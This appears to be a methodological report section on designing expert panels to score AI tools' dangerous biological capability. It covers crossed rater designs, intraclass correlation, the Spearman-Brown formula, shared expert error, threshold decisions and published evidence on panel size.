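Specialists can fairly object that an outsider's score is partly guesswork. The grant experiment gave no sign of that, but suppose outsiders' scores on a biological panel are noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points compared with 1 point for specialists.

Replacing one of a tool's two specialists with an outsider then raises the random error of the average score from 0.71 to 0.90 points and halves the own-field effect on that average. For a single tool, this reduces the total error only if the own-field effect is larger than about 0.65 points. For the average of six tools in a category, the threshold falls to about 0.26 points, because averaging across tools reduces random error but not the own-field effect. Outsiders are therefore much easier to justify for comparing categories than for judging one tool.

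The organiser can also leave the outsiders' scores out of the published average and use them only to estimate the own-field effect. Similarly, the film scores at Keele did not count directly towards the filmed students' marks.

A harder objection is that outsiders may all miss a difficulty the specialists know about, which would make the specialists appear to have a negative own-field effect when they are right. Crossing measures the gap between specialists and outsiders but doesn't show who is closer to the truth. An organiser who finds a large gap should ask both sides for their reasons before subtracting anything. It also helps to choose outsiders who can follow the tool's technical paper, which a biologist from another field usually can and a former police officer usually can't.

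### A plan for 24 tools and eight experts

For example, a panel might have two experts from each of four fields (protein design, virology, immune modelling and genome assembly) and six tools to judge in each field. Each expert scores all six tools in their own field and two from each of the other three. That makes 12 tools per expert and 96 ratings in all, half of them from experts outside the tool's field. The table shows who scores the protein design tools.

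| Protein design tool | Specialists | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both protein designers | Virologist 1, genome expert 2 |
| 2 | Both protein designers | Virologist 1, immunologist 1 |
| 3 | Both protein designers | Immunologist 1, genome expert 1 |
| 4 | Both protein designers | Genome expert 1, virologist 2 |
| 5 | Both protein designers | Virologist 2, immunologist 2 |
| 6 | Both protein designers | Immunologist 2, genome expert 2 |

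The other categories follow the same pattern. The two outsiders for a tool always come from different fields, and each shares one of their two tools with the next outsider in the chain. The organiser should number the tools by lot and give each expert their 12 in a random order, so that nobody scores all the tools from their own field first.

McEwen (2015), in *Development of a Software Prototype for Generating and Classifying Incomplete Many-Facet-Rasch Model*, generated designs for this same case of eight raters and 24 items. Designs with the same number of raters per item could differ greatly in how well they linked the panel, so counting ratings is not enough to check a plan. McEwen recommends drawing the network of links before collecting any scores.

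A plan with fewer ratings shows why. With one specialist and one outsider per tool, the total falls to 48 ratings, the same as in the nested design. But if expert 1 in each field shares tools only with the other experts numbered 1, the panel splits into two groups of four that have no tool in common. Half the tools then can't be compared with the other half, even though every count looks right. Exchanging a few outsiders between the groups fixes this without adding ratings.

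Even the 96-rating plan gives imprecise results. If scores scatter by 1 point, the margin on a comparison between two categories is at least 0.8 points, so eight experts could not reliably settle the half-point difference in the worked example. In a single field, the plan would often miss a one-point own-field effect, as large as the one in grant review. The average effect across all four fields has a margin of about 0.4 points, so the plan would probably detect a one-point effect if all the specialists leaned the same way.

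## Calculating how many raters a score needs

In the plan for 24 tools and eight experts, four people score each tool. Whether four is enough depends on how much the tools really differ and how much raters disagree about the same tool.

Suppose the tools' true levels of danger have a standard deviation of 1 point, and one rater's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Independent sources of variation add up when expressed as variances, which are squared standard deviations. The scores therefore have a variance of 1 from the tools and 2.25 from the raters, so the tools account for 1 ÷ 3.25, or 31%, of the total. This share is the intraclass correlation (ICC). For a single rater:

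ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + error variance)

If four raters score each tool and the organiser averages their scores, the error variance falls to a quarter of 2.25, or 0.56. The ICC of the average is then 1 ÷ 1.56, or 0.64. For n raters:

ICC of the average = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + error variance ÷ n)

Dividing by n is the ordinary rule for the mean of a sample, as ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*.

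### What to include in the error

Different versions of the ICC can have very different values for the same data. The main choice is whether to count differences in rater severity as error. In the example, suppose 0.75 of the error variance of 2.25 comes from some raters scoring everything higher than others do. The agreement ICC, which includes this part, is 0.31. The consistency ICC leaves it out and is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.40.

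Ten Hove and colleagues recommend the agreement ICC when someone will compare the scores with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, because a severe rater can move an item past that standard. For a ranking, the consistency ICC is enough if the same people rated every item. If different people rated different items, some of the variation in severity affects the ranking, since a tool can rank first because the two people who rated it happened to be severe. Biological panels usually have a threshold and seldom have everyone score every item, so they should nearly always use the agreement ICC.

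Calculating both the consistency ICC and the agreement ICC is still useful because, according to *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019), a consistency ICC well above the agreement ICC is a sign that raters differ systematically.

Both versions need at least two ratings per item, because a single high rating could reflect either a dangerous tool or an easily alarmed rater. For an accurate estimate, ten Hove and colleagues advise at least three. An organiser who can have only one or two raters score each tool could first have three or more score a subset of the tools.

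### The Spearman-Brown formula

An organiser who knows the ICC for one rater can predict it for any number of raters without knowing the variances themselves. Set the total variance of a single score to 1. The items' share is then the ICC, and the error's share is 1 − ICC. Averaging n raters leaves the items' share alone and divides the error by n:

ICC of the average = ICC ÷ (ICC + (1 − ICC) ÷ n)

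Multiplying the top and bottom by n gives the formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

ICC of the average = n × ICC ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

They wanted to know how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions, and raters take the place of questions here. Solving for n gives the number of raters needed to reach a target:

n = target × (1 − ICC) ÷ (ICC × (1 − target))

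The returns diminish quickly. With a single-rater ICC of 0.31, two raters give 0.47, four give 0.64, eight give 0.78 and sixteen give 0.88.

*Better Together*, a study of people who graded intelligence reports, found an average ICC of 0.50 for pairs of raters. From that, the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen, close to the study's figures of 0.61 and 0.90. This is a weak test of the formula, because an ICC for averaged scores already relies on much the same assumptions.

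### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists each rated the same 360 replies from four language models. The models were replying to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences.

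The pooled ICC for one rater was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between replies. The formula gives a reliability of 0.53 for the average of three raters. Reaching 0.7 would take seven raters, and reaching 0.8 would take eleven. The table applies the formula to some of the separate factors.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Raters for 0.7 | Raters for 0.8 |
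|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.56 | 6 | 10 |
| All eight factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.53 | 7 | 11 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.41 | 11 | 18 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.37 | 13 | 21 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.22 | 25 | 42 |

The pooled figure is higher than the figure for six of the eight factors, probably because pooling counts differences between factors as real differences between items. The two harm factors, which are closest to what a biological panel judges, would need about 20 raters to reach 0.8, rather than eleven.

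Low figures also occur outside psychiatry. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports an ICC of 0.246 for one rater's score on patient safety and 0.494 for the average of three raters' scores.

None of these numbers applies directly to biology, but they suggest that an organiser without pilot data shouldn't assume a single-rater ICC much above 0.3.

### Why more psychiatrists might not settle it

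The formula treats disagreement as random error of the same size for every item. The psychiatrists' disagreement was neither random nor uniform.

One psychiatrist, Rater A, scored higher than another, Rater C, in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The widest gap was on boundaries, which covers whether a reply is clear about the AI's limitations. Rater A averaged 3.8, while Rater C averaged 2.1 and gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. In interviews afterwards, Rater C said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

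More raters would make the average on boundaries more stable, but its value would still depend on how many of them thought like A and how many like C. The formula predicts how well the result would repeat with other psychiatrists drawn from the same mix, but it doesn't show whether that mix is right.

Jafari and colleagues go further and conclude that neither averaging scores nor adding raters can resolve this sort of disagreement. That seems right for boundaries, where the psychiatrists disagreed about what an AI ought to do and there was no fact for the average to approach. Biological panels have to judge both whether a tool would get someone past a particular obstacle, which is a question of fact even if nobody can check it, and whether the help counts as "significant", which is closer to the psychiatrists' dispute.

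Jafari and colleagues also describe raters as disagreeing most on the most safety-critical replies, those about suicide and self-harm. Ratings of replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts lay 0.60 points from their average, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations produced marginally more disagreement than either. Because error variance grows with the square of the error, a reply about suicide would need about 70% more raters than one about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder to get an equally precise average. An organiser who plans with a pooled ICC will therefore have too few raters on the items where mistakes do the most harm.

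Asking the same raters more questions doesn't make up for this. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the second score added little information. Amazon's raters gave 17 numbers per plan, some of which may overlap in the same way.

### The ICC depends on which items are in the set

Because the ICC is a share of total variation, it changes with the items even if the raters stay the same. In the opening example, the tools' true levels had a standard deviation of 1 point, the single-rater ICC was 0.31, and averaging nine raters' scores would raise the ICC to 0.8. If the organiser keeps only a shortlist of similar tools, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the single-rater ICC falls to 0.10 even though the raters are as careful as before. Reaching 0.8 then takes 36 raters.

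*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) found this in real grant reviews. Using scores from the full range of applications to two US organisations, it showed that estimates of reliability will often be zero when they are based only on proposals of similar quality. An earlier study's finding of zero reliability among top-quality proposals therefore may not mean that the reviewers were guessing.

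If RAND asked a second group to re-score only the 13 Red tools in the Global Risk Index, a low ICC would mean that the panel could not reliably order the tools within the Red group, not that the original grades were careless. The order may not matter if all 13 tools get the same treatment. A bigger worry is that adding a dozen obviously harmless tools to a list raises the ICC without making any difficult judgement more reliable.

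The ICC can be negative in very small samples. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 21 AI-written analyses for a lung cancer study on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which system had written each one. Their scores for overall quality differed by only 0.67 points on average, but the ICC was −0.15 for a single rater and −0.36 for the average of the two.

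A share of variation can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be, because of how the variance between items is calculated. The calculation takes the variance of the items' average scores and subtracts what rater error alone would have produced. If each rater's error variance is 0.40, the averages of two raters should have a variance of 0.20 even among identical items. If the observed variance of the averages is only 0.15, the estimated variance between items is −0.05 and the ICC is about −0.14. Liljequist and colleagues call a negative value simply a bad estimate, which is more likely when there are few items.

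Yao and colleagues sensibly concluded that the experts' averages were not stable measures of quality. The ICC can also be low when everything scores near the top. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports an ICC of −0.123 for a model that both raters (themselves AI systems) scored near the ceiling. A biological panel that gave nearly every plan a zero would also have a low ICC, even if the zeros were correct.

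### The wrong side of a cut-off

Many panels are set up to decide whether something exceeds a threshold. Suppose an organiser will restrict any tool with an average score above 3.5, and one tool's true level is 3.0. If each rater's error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent, the average of n raters has a standard error of 1 ÷ √n points. The panel would then wrongly restrict the tool 24% of the time with two raters, 13% with five and 6% with ten.

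The number of raters needed depends most on how far a tool's score is from the cut-off, and it roughly quadruples each time that distance halves. To keep the chance of a wrong decision at 5%, a tool one point from the cut-off needs three raters, a tool half a point away needs 11, and a tool a quarter of a point away needs 44.

Nobody knows in advance how far a tool's average score will be from the cut-off, but the first few scores give a rough idea. An organiser could start with two or three raters per tool and add more where the average is close to the cut-off. Amazon's rule instead adds a rater after a large disagreement, so scores of 5 and 9 on its 11-point scale would have brought in a third rater even if the cut-off was 2.

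If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the organiser can also move the line instead of adding raters. With five raters and a line at 3.5, a tool that is truly half a point above the line escapes restriction 13% of the time. Lowering the line to 3.0 cuts that to about 1%, but a tool with a true level of 3.0 is then restricted half the time. A government might accept that if restriction means a closer look, but probably not if it means a ban.

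Some organisers instead select the highest-scoring items. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) relates the ICC to the error rate of such selections. Suppose a panel flags the ten highest-scoring tools out of 50, and both the true levels and the errors are normally distributed. With the psychiatrists' pooled ICC and one rater per tool, five or six of the ten would not belong in the true top ten. With three raters it would be about four, and with eleven raters two or three. Even at a reliability of 0.8, which many fields would call excellent, about a quarter of the flagged tools would not belong there.

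These error rates are minimums because they assume that the average score from an unlimited number of raters would be correct. If the experts share a bias, the real error rate is higher.

### Error that experts share

Experts can make the same mistake because they read the same papers, trained in the same laboratories or share an assumption about what attackers find hard. For example, every group of forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the Active Site trial.

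To see what this does to an average, split each rater's error into a part that all the raters share for a given item and a part that belongs to that rater alone. Let r be the shared fraction of the error variance. Averaging shrinks the individual part but leaves the shared part as it was:

variance of the average = error variance × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If the errors were fully independent, the variance would be the error variance divided by n. Dividing the error variance by the actual variance of the average therefore gives the number of independent experts who would do equally well:

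effective number of experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

As the number of experts n grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ r, where r is the shared part. If the shared part is 30%, no panel can be worth more than 3.3 independent experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this kind of limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". The table uses the earlier example of the tool half a point below the cut-off.

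| Raters | Wrong side, independent errors | Wrong side, 30% shared | Effective number, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 24% | 27% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 13% | 23% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6% | 21% | 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 19% | 3.1 |
| No limit | 0% | 18% | 3.3 |

Going from two raters to ten cuts the chance of a wrong decision by three quarters if their errors are independent, but by less than a quarter if 30% of the error is shared. With that much shared error, the chance never falls below 18%, however many raters are added. For a tool that is a full point from the line, it can still be reduced to 5%, but this takes 11 raters instead of the three needed when errors are independent.

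The 30% is an illustration. No known study has measured the shared part for biological panels, and it can't be estimated from the scores alone, because an error that every rater makes about the same tool looks exactly like a real feature of the tool.

Shared error also inflates the ICC, because it makes raters agree more. Suppose the variance between tools is 1, the error variance is 1, and raters share 30% of that error variance. Real differences in danger account for 50% of the variance in one rater's scores, but the measured ICC is 0.65. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives 0.95 for ten raters, although only 73% of the variation in their average would reflect real differences in danger. The 0.95 correctly predicts how well the scores would repeat with ten more experts of the same kind, because those experts would repeat the same mistakes.

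### When a different expert is worth more than another one

The psychologist Robin Hogarth approached the problem from the experts' judgements rather than their errors. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula from Hogarth's 1978 paper, in which validity is the correlation between a judgement and the truth:

validity of the average = √n × average validity ÷ √(1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between experts)

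Suppose each expert has a validity of 0.6 and the experts' judgements have a correlation of 0.8 with one another. A panel of five would have a validity of 0.65, and even an unlimited number of experts would reach only 0.67. Two experts with the same individual validity but a correlation of only 0.5 between their judgements would reach 0.69. Hogarth concluded that adding experts who lower the average correlation is worth more than adding those with the highest individual validity.

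Correlations measured between experts in other fields are high. Broomell and Budescu list figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and they suggest that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. But experts also agree when they are all correct, so a high correlation is a problem only if their validity is low, and biological panels seldom have a way to check their experts' validity.

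Drawing experts from two fields could make the panel in the cut-off example more accurate. Suppose experts in one field share 30% of their error with each other and none with experts in a second field. A panel of ten from one field would put the tool on the wrong side of the cut-off 21% of the time, compared with 14% for a panel of five from each field. With three from each field, the figure would be 17%, which is still lower than a single-field panel of any size could achieve.

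The mixed panel's advantage depends on the second field's experts being nearly as good as the first's. If their error is 1.5 points rather than 1, the mixed panel of ten is wrong 20% of the time and loses almost all of its advantage. Adding a person who knows nothing about the subject would greatly lower the correlation between raters but make the average worse.

Experts from another field may also need different evidence for their judgements to be independent. Broomell and Budescu model each expert's judgement as a weighted average of pieces of information plus random error. In their model, the correlation between experts' judgements depends above all on how closely those pieces of information agree. If one expert relies entirely on a tool's benchmark scores and another entirely on its laboratory results, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.8, the experts' judgements will also have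 a correlation of about 0.8 before random error, even though they used different evidence. A virologist and a software engineer who read the same developer's paper will therefore be less independent than their different professions suggest.

The number of raters needed depends on the decision. Two or three per tool may be enough to decide which of several dozen tools deserve a closer look, since a later stage can catch some mistakes. A decision to restrict one tool that scores close to the line could need ten or more, provided the raters' errors are mostly independent. If the organiser suspects those errors are correlated, the next place on the panel should go to someone from another field, and some of the budget may be better spent on a laboratory test.

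## What studies of panel size have found

The Spearman-Brown formula only predicts how stable an average will be. Researchers have also studied how much real panels' answers change when their members change. Nobody is known to have done this for dangerous biological capability. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, research funding and food safety, and recommended panel sizes range from six to 80 experts.

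### Drawing 23 experts from a hat

Later guides to the Delphi method often cite *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005), which tested whether a panel of only 23 experts in healthcare quality could give stable results. The experts rated 54 items for a patient safety tool on a scale from 1 (unimportant) to 4 (very important). Akins and colleagues then used bootstrapping, in which a computer picks one of the 23 answers at random, puts it back, and repeats until it has 23 answers, some of them duplicates. The computer then calculates the average. They ran this process 1,000 times and then 2,000 times.

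The averages barely changed in the simulations. The first item averaged 3.64 in the original panel and in both simulations, while the standard deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.12. Akins and colleagues concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts gives reliable results.

Both results were bound to come out as they did. Resampled averages always centre on the original average. The 0.12 is the standard deviation of a thousand averages, not of individual opinions, and dividing 0.57 by the square root of 23 gives the same figure without any simulation. If all 23 experts had misread a question in the same way, every resample would have repeated the mistake, because it drew only on their answers.

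The original ratings are more informative than the simulation. The item that divided the experts most averaged 2.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.42 to 3.23, so another 23 experts of the same kind could easily have put it above 3. Only about 100 people in the United States met the entry criteria, and the panel included nearly a quarter of them. If the organisers had picked them at random, covering that much of the field would have narrowed the interval by about 12%. Some specialities in biology are just as small, so this effect is relevant there too, but a panel's ratings could still differ from those of the rest of the field.

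### Small panels drawn from large ones

Resampling is more useful when researchers draw small panels from a large one. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, criticised the earlier study for generating huge samples from 23 people. Their own data came from 91 experts who judged 205 ideas for research on newborn health, mostly by answering yes, no or not sure to questions about each idea. They drew 1,000 random panels of each size from 15 to 90 and compared each panel's top 20 ideas with the full panel's top 20.

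Panels of 15 typically matched 12 of the full panel's top 20, and panels of 55 matched 15. Even panels of 90 matched only 16, because drawing with replacement picks some experts twice and misses others. The full panel's list is also only one sample of opinion, so a newly recruited panel of 91 would probably not have reproduced it either.

*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, a history of this way of setting priorities, says one purpose of Yoshida's work was to answer reviewers who suspected that another group of experts would produce a very different ranking. Random draws can test this only for groups with the same mix of people. Experts based in low- and middle-income countries gave the ideas a median total score of 72 out of 100, compared with 57 from those in high-income countries. On whether a project would help the most vulnerable, the scores were 72 and 48. A panel drawn at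 random from the 91 experts will usually include both groups, but an organiser who recruits only from high-income countries will get the view of experts there, however many they recruit.

Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, applied the same approach to three larger surveys, with 175, 333 and 553 usable participants. Two were about reporting clinical trials and one was about burn care. Participants rated between 22 and 88 items on scales of nine or ten points. For each random panel, Manyara and colleagues counted how many items had exactly the same median rating as in the full survey and how many reached consensus. An item could reach consensus, for instance, if at least 70% of people rated it critical and fewer than 15% rated it unimportant. The table shows averages over the three surveys.

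| People in the panel | Medians that match the full survey | Items reaching consensus | Interquartile range of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 69% | 15 points |
| 40 | 76% | 69% | 12 points |
| 60 | 81% | 68% | 11 points |
| 80 | 84% | 68% | 11 points |
| 160 | 87% | 68% | 7 points |

Manyara and colleagues recommend panels of 60 to 80 people, because at that size 80% of medians match exactly. They chose the 80% threshold themselves. Requiring an exact match is strict, since a median of 7 instead of 8 counts as a failure even if the difference would not change what anyone does.

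The consensus column shows only how many items passed, so it is weaker support for small panels than it appears. Two panels of 20 could each approve 15 of 22 items without approving the same 15.

They also suggest that 20 to 30 people may be enough for each type of participant, such as clinicians or patients. This advice is weaker because only 64% to 77% of medians matched at that size, and some of the simulated groups were larger than the real ones. In one survey, for example, the results for 100 clinicians came from only 29 real ones, which is the same problem as in the study of 23 experts.

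The analysis left out everyone who answered "unsure" or skipped an item, which removed 241 of the 794 people in the burn care survey. Experts on a biological panel will often have good reason to skip a tool they don't understand, so these figures may not apply to such a panel.

### Three panels for the same operation

A more direct test is to give several panels the same job. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, did this for the RAND method of deciding when a medical procedure is appropriate. Three panels of nine experts judged operations that restore blood flow to the heart, and three more judged hysterectomy. The researchers drew the members at random, within specialities, from nominees of the professional societies. Each panel independently rated the same clinical scenarios from 1 to 9.

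The three heart panels agreed on whether an operation was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of scenarios. Among the three hysterectomy panels, agreement ranged from 70% to 88%. All six panels had nine members, so something other than size must explain the difference, perhaps the state of the evidence on each operation.

Even the 95% agreement could be largely due to chance. If two panels each picked 5% of scenarios at random to call inappropriate, they would still agree on about 90% of scenarios, because neither would pick most of them. The kappa statistic measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. For inappropriate operations, kappa was only 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels. The heart panels agreed much more about which operations were necessary, with a kappa of 0.83.

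Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The share of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, so one panel's criteria would have ruled out about twice as many operations as another's. The share classed as necessary varied by only 20%. The researchers called the method "far from perfect" and advised against using it alone to direct individual patients' care, though they thought it could help compare populations. Shekelle also co-wrote a later review with a more favourable conclusion in its title, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012). Both judgements can be right, because a method can be good enough for comparing hospitals but too inconsistent for deciding one patient's care.

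This is stronger evidence than resampling, since each panel consisted of new people who went through the whole process. But every panel had nine members, so the results don't show how much better a panel of 18 would have done.

### Grant reviewers and the funding line

Research funders send the same proposal to several reviewers, so their records show how much reviewers disagree. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites ICCs of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 in six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. If these figures describe a single reviewer's score, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that funders would need 4 to 19 reviewers per proposal to reach a reliability of 0.8. If they describe the average of three reviewers' scores, funders would need about three times as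 many.

Choosing reviewers more carefully may not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues looked for links between disagreement in their Norwegian reviews and factors such as the reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise. They found several, but most were small.

The disagreement matters most near the cut-off. Gallo and colleagues set a hypothetical funding line and checked whether each pair of reviewers fell on the same side of it. Pairs agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but on only 33% to 35% of the best ones, and pairs with more expertise did no better. Yet reviewers' scores were further apart on the poorer applications. Two reviewers who rate an application "fair" and "deficient" disagree by a full point but both reject it, whereas a similar gap between "excellent" and "good" can put them on opposite sides of the line. How consistent the reviews look therefore depends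 on whether one compares scores or verdicts.

Funders can also check reviewers' scores against later results, which biological panels can't do. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a reanalysis of about 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health. The scores helped to identify the top 2%, but between there and the top 20% they barely predicted which projects would do well. Within the top 20% as a whole, choosing the better-scored of two grants would have identified the more successful one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agency's funding line usually falls between the top 10% and the top 20%. Citations and patents are crude measures of success, and the top 2% may owe some of theirs to reputation, but the scores still predicted success poorly in the range where funding is decided.

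### Experts tested on known answers

The medical panels could measure only whether experts agreed. To test whether larger panels are more accurate, organisers can use seed questions, whose answers they know and the experts don't. In *When are there too many experts?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Heuff (2025) used 15 such questions that 43 experts had answered for the Dutch public health institute. For each question, each expert gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

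Heuff drew random panels of different sizes, combined their answers in five ways and gave each combination a calibration score from 0 to 1, which reflects how well the true answers fit the stated ranges. One method gave every expert equal weight. The other four used Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on the seed questions. The scores tended to peak at six to eight experts and then decline, so Heuff recommends panels of that size.

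A ninth expert is unlikely to make a panel worse, and the published scores suggest another explanation. With 15 questions, a panel gets the highest possible score, 0.97, when 13 true answers fall inside its ranges, one falls below and one falls above. That is as close to 90% inside as 15 questions allow. If all 15 fall inside, the score drops to 0.36 or lower because the ranges look too wide.

Heuff also scored 26 real panels, which the institute had formed from the same 43 people to estimate how various pathogens spread. With equal weights, the seven panels with 15 or more members all scored either 0.36 or 0.29. Working back through the formula shows that each of the seven had captured all 15 true answers, so they lost points because their ranges were too wide. Combining the distributions of people who disagree tends to widen the range, and this probably explains part of the decline in the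 random panels too.

Two answers out of 15 can thus move a panel's score from 0.36 to 0.97, so the score is far too sensitive for choosing between eight experts and 15. The weighted panels have a further advantage because the same questions set the weights and tested the result. Heuff warns that the findings may not hold for other experts or questions. They don't clearly hold even for the real panels, where membership mattered more than size. With equal weights, one panel of five scored 0.04 while others of the same size scored 0.43.

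The more useful finding may be that 34 of the 43 experts individually scored below 0.05, the usual threshold for acceptable calibration. Most of them gave ranges that missed the true value far too often. Another Delft bachelor's thesis, by Harkema (2022), suggests that Cooke's method may work mainly by reducing the influence of poor performers. If so, an organiser who can test experts may gain more from identifying which ones to discount than from recruiting a few more.

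### Where the rules of thumb come from

Most organisers use a customary number of experts instead of consulting these studies, and seven is a common minimum. Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, used seven experts to judge the risk of spreading disease by releasing the sihek, a kingfisher that is extinct in the wild, on a Pacific atoll. They cited a recommendation from Gregory and colleagues for this number but gave no data to support it.

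*From Opinions to Outcomes* (Ramadurai, Herasevich and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of published Delphi studies in which panels ranged from three people to more than 400, with a median of 17. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same median for studies that chose indicators of healthcare quality, probably from the same review, and adds that the middle half of panels had 11 to 31 members. These figures describe what organisers did, and many of them presumably stopped at around 17 because they ran out of time or willing experts.

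Naqvi and colleagues also give the familiar range of 10 to 30 experts for a panel from one discipline, and 30 to 90 for a mixed one. They call such figures illustrative and based on what people have found workable. Ramadurai and colleagues suggest 10 to 15 for similar experts and up to 20 for a mixed group. The two ranges for mixed panels do not overlap, which is less surprising given that neither paper tested its figures.

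*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (Shang, 2023) recommends 8 to 23 experts. Eight is the lower end of what Shang describes as usual practice, and 23 apparently comes from the bootstrapping study by Akins and colleagues, which Shang mentions just beforehand and calls dated. Akins and colleagues invited 22 or 23 experts because they wanted at least 15 and expected about 70% to respond, and everyone they signed up took part. They had not set out to test a panel of 23, but their allowance for dropouts came to be treated as evidence that 23 experts are enough, and then as an upper limit.

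People also cite a range of 8 to 15, but no known study supports it. Its ends match Shang's lower figure and the number Akins and colleagues first hoped for, though that may be a coincidence.

Numbers backed by data can also lose their qualifications when repeated. In *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, 42 experts scored research ideas, and the paper states that 40 or more experts ensure stable, replicable rankings. That is fair for the overall order of a long list. But funders read the top of the list, and in the newborn health data, a quarter of the top 20 still changed with panels of 55.

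| Suggested size | Source | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 | Gregory and colleagues, cited by Ewen and colleagues | A recommendation |
| 6 to 8 | Heuff | Data from 43 experts and 15 questions |
| 8 to 23 | Shang | Custom, plus one flawed simulation |
| 10 to 15, or up to 20 if mixed | Ramadurai and colleagues | Custom |
| 10 to 30, or 30 to 90 if mixed | Naqvi and colleagues | Custom |
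| 45 to 55 | Yoshida and colleagues | Data on the ranking of 205 ideas |
| 60 to 80 | Manyara and colleagues | Data on median ratings in three surveys |

### Why the answers differ so much

The studies with data disagree largely because they measured different things, and one dataset can give several answers. Heuff's results settled at six to eight experts when the members' estimates were combined, but at 15 to 20 when their individual scores were averaged. Yoshida and colleagues found that once a panel had 45 members, its ranking of all 205 ideas had a correlation of 0.95 with the full panel's ranking. Much of that correlation comes from easy comparisons between high-scoring and low-scoring ideas. The top 20 have closer scores, so small changes in score rearrange them.

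The reliability of a consensus verdict depends on how close expert opinion is to the cut-off. Suppose a panel declares a consensus when at least 70% of its members call a tool dangerous, and 60% of all qualified experts would call it dangerous. A panel of ten will wrongly declare a consensus 38% of the time, a panel of 20 will 25% of the time, and a panel of 60 will about 7% of the time. If 95% of experts agreed, a panel of ten would nearly always reach the right verdict.

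Probabilities are harder still, because opinions can differ by factors of hundreds and no upper end of the scale keeps them close together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, the middle half of the estimates of epidemic risk spanned a 200-fold range. If an organiser picked seven people at random from a population with those opinions, the panel's median would fall outside that range about 14% of the time. With 21 people, it would do so only about 1% of the time, but it could still vary widely within the range.

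The sihek panel had similar trouble with less extreme questions. Ewen and colleagues compared every pair of experts and found that their best guesses differed, on average, by 94% to 151% of the pair's mean, depending on the pathogen. For a single pair, a gap that size means one guess is about three to seven times the other. After the experts saw one another's anonymous answers, discussed them and had a chance to revise their own, disagreement grew on nine of the 20 questions, shrank on seven and stayed the same on four. The experts had received no formal training beforehand. Training might have helped, but Ewen and colleagues think the experts disagreed mostly because they held different views of how the diseases would behave.

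### Which findings carry over to biological capability

The recommended sizes can't be compared directly with the size of Amazon's panel. In the studies that resampled large panels, nearly everyone had rated every item, so the panel size was also the number of raters per item. Amazon's study had two technical raters per plan, and that is the number to compare with the recommended sizes.

The participants also differed from a panel of virologists. The burn care survey included patients, and the trial-reporting surveys included funders and members of the public or other end users. Virologists might agree more than such a mixed group, and so need a smaller panel, or they might share a mistake that a mixed group would have exposed. None of the resampling studies can show which, because they compared small panels only with larger ones of the same composition.

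The problem with cases near a cut-off probably also applies to panels judging biological capability. It appeared in grant review, it follows from simple arithmetic, and nothing about biology would prevent it.

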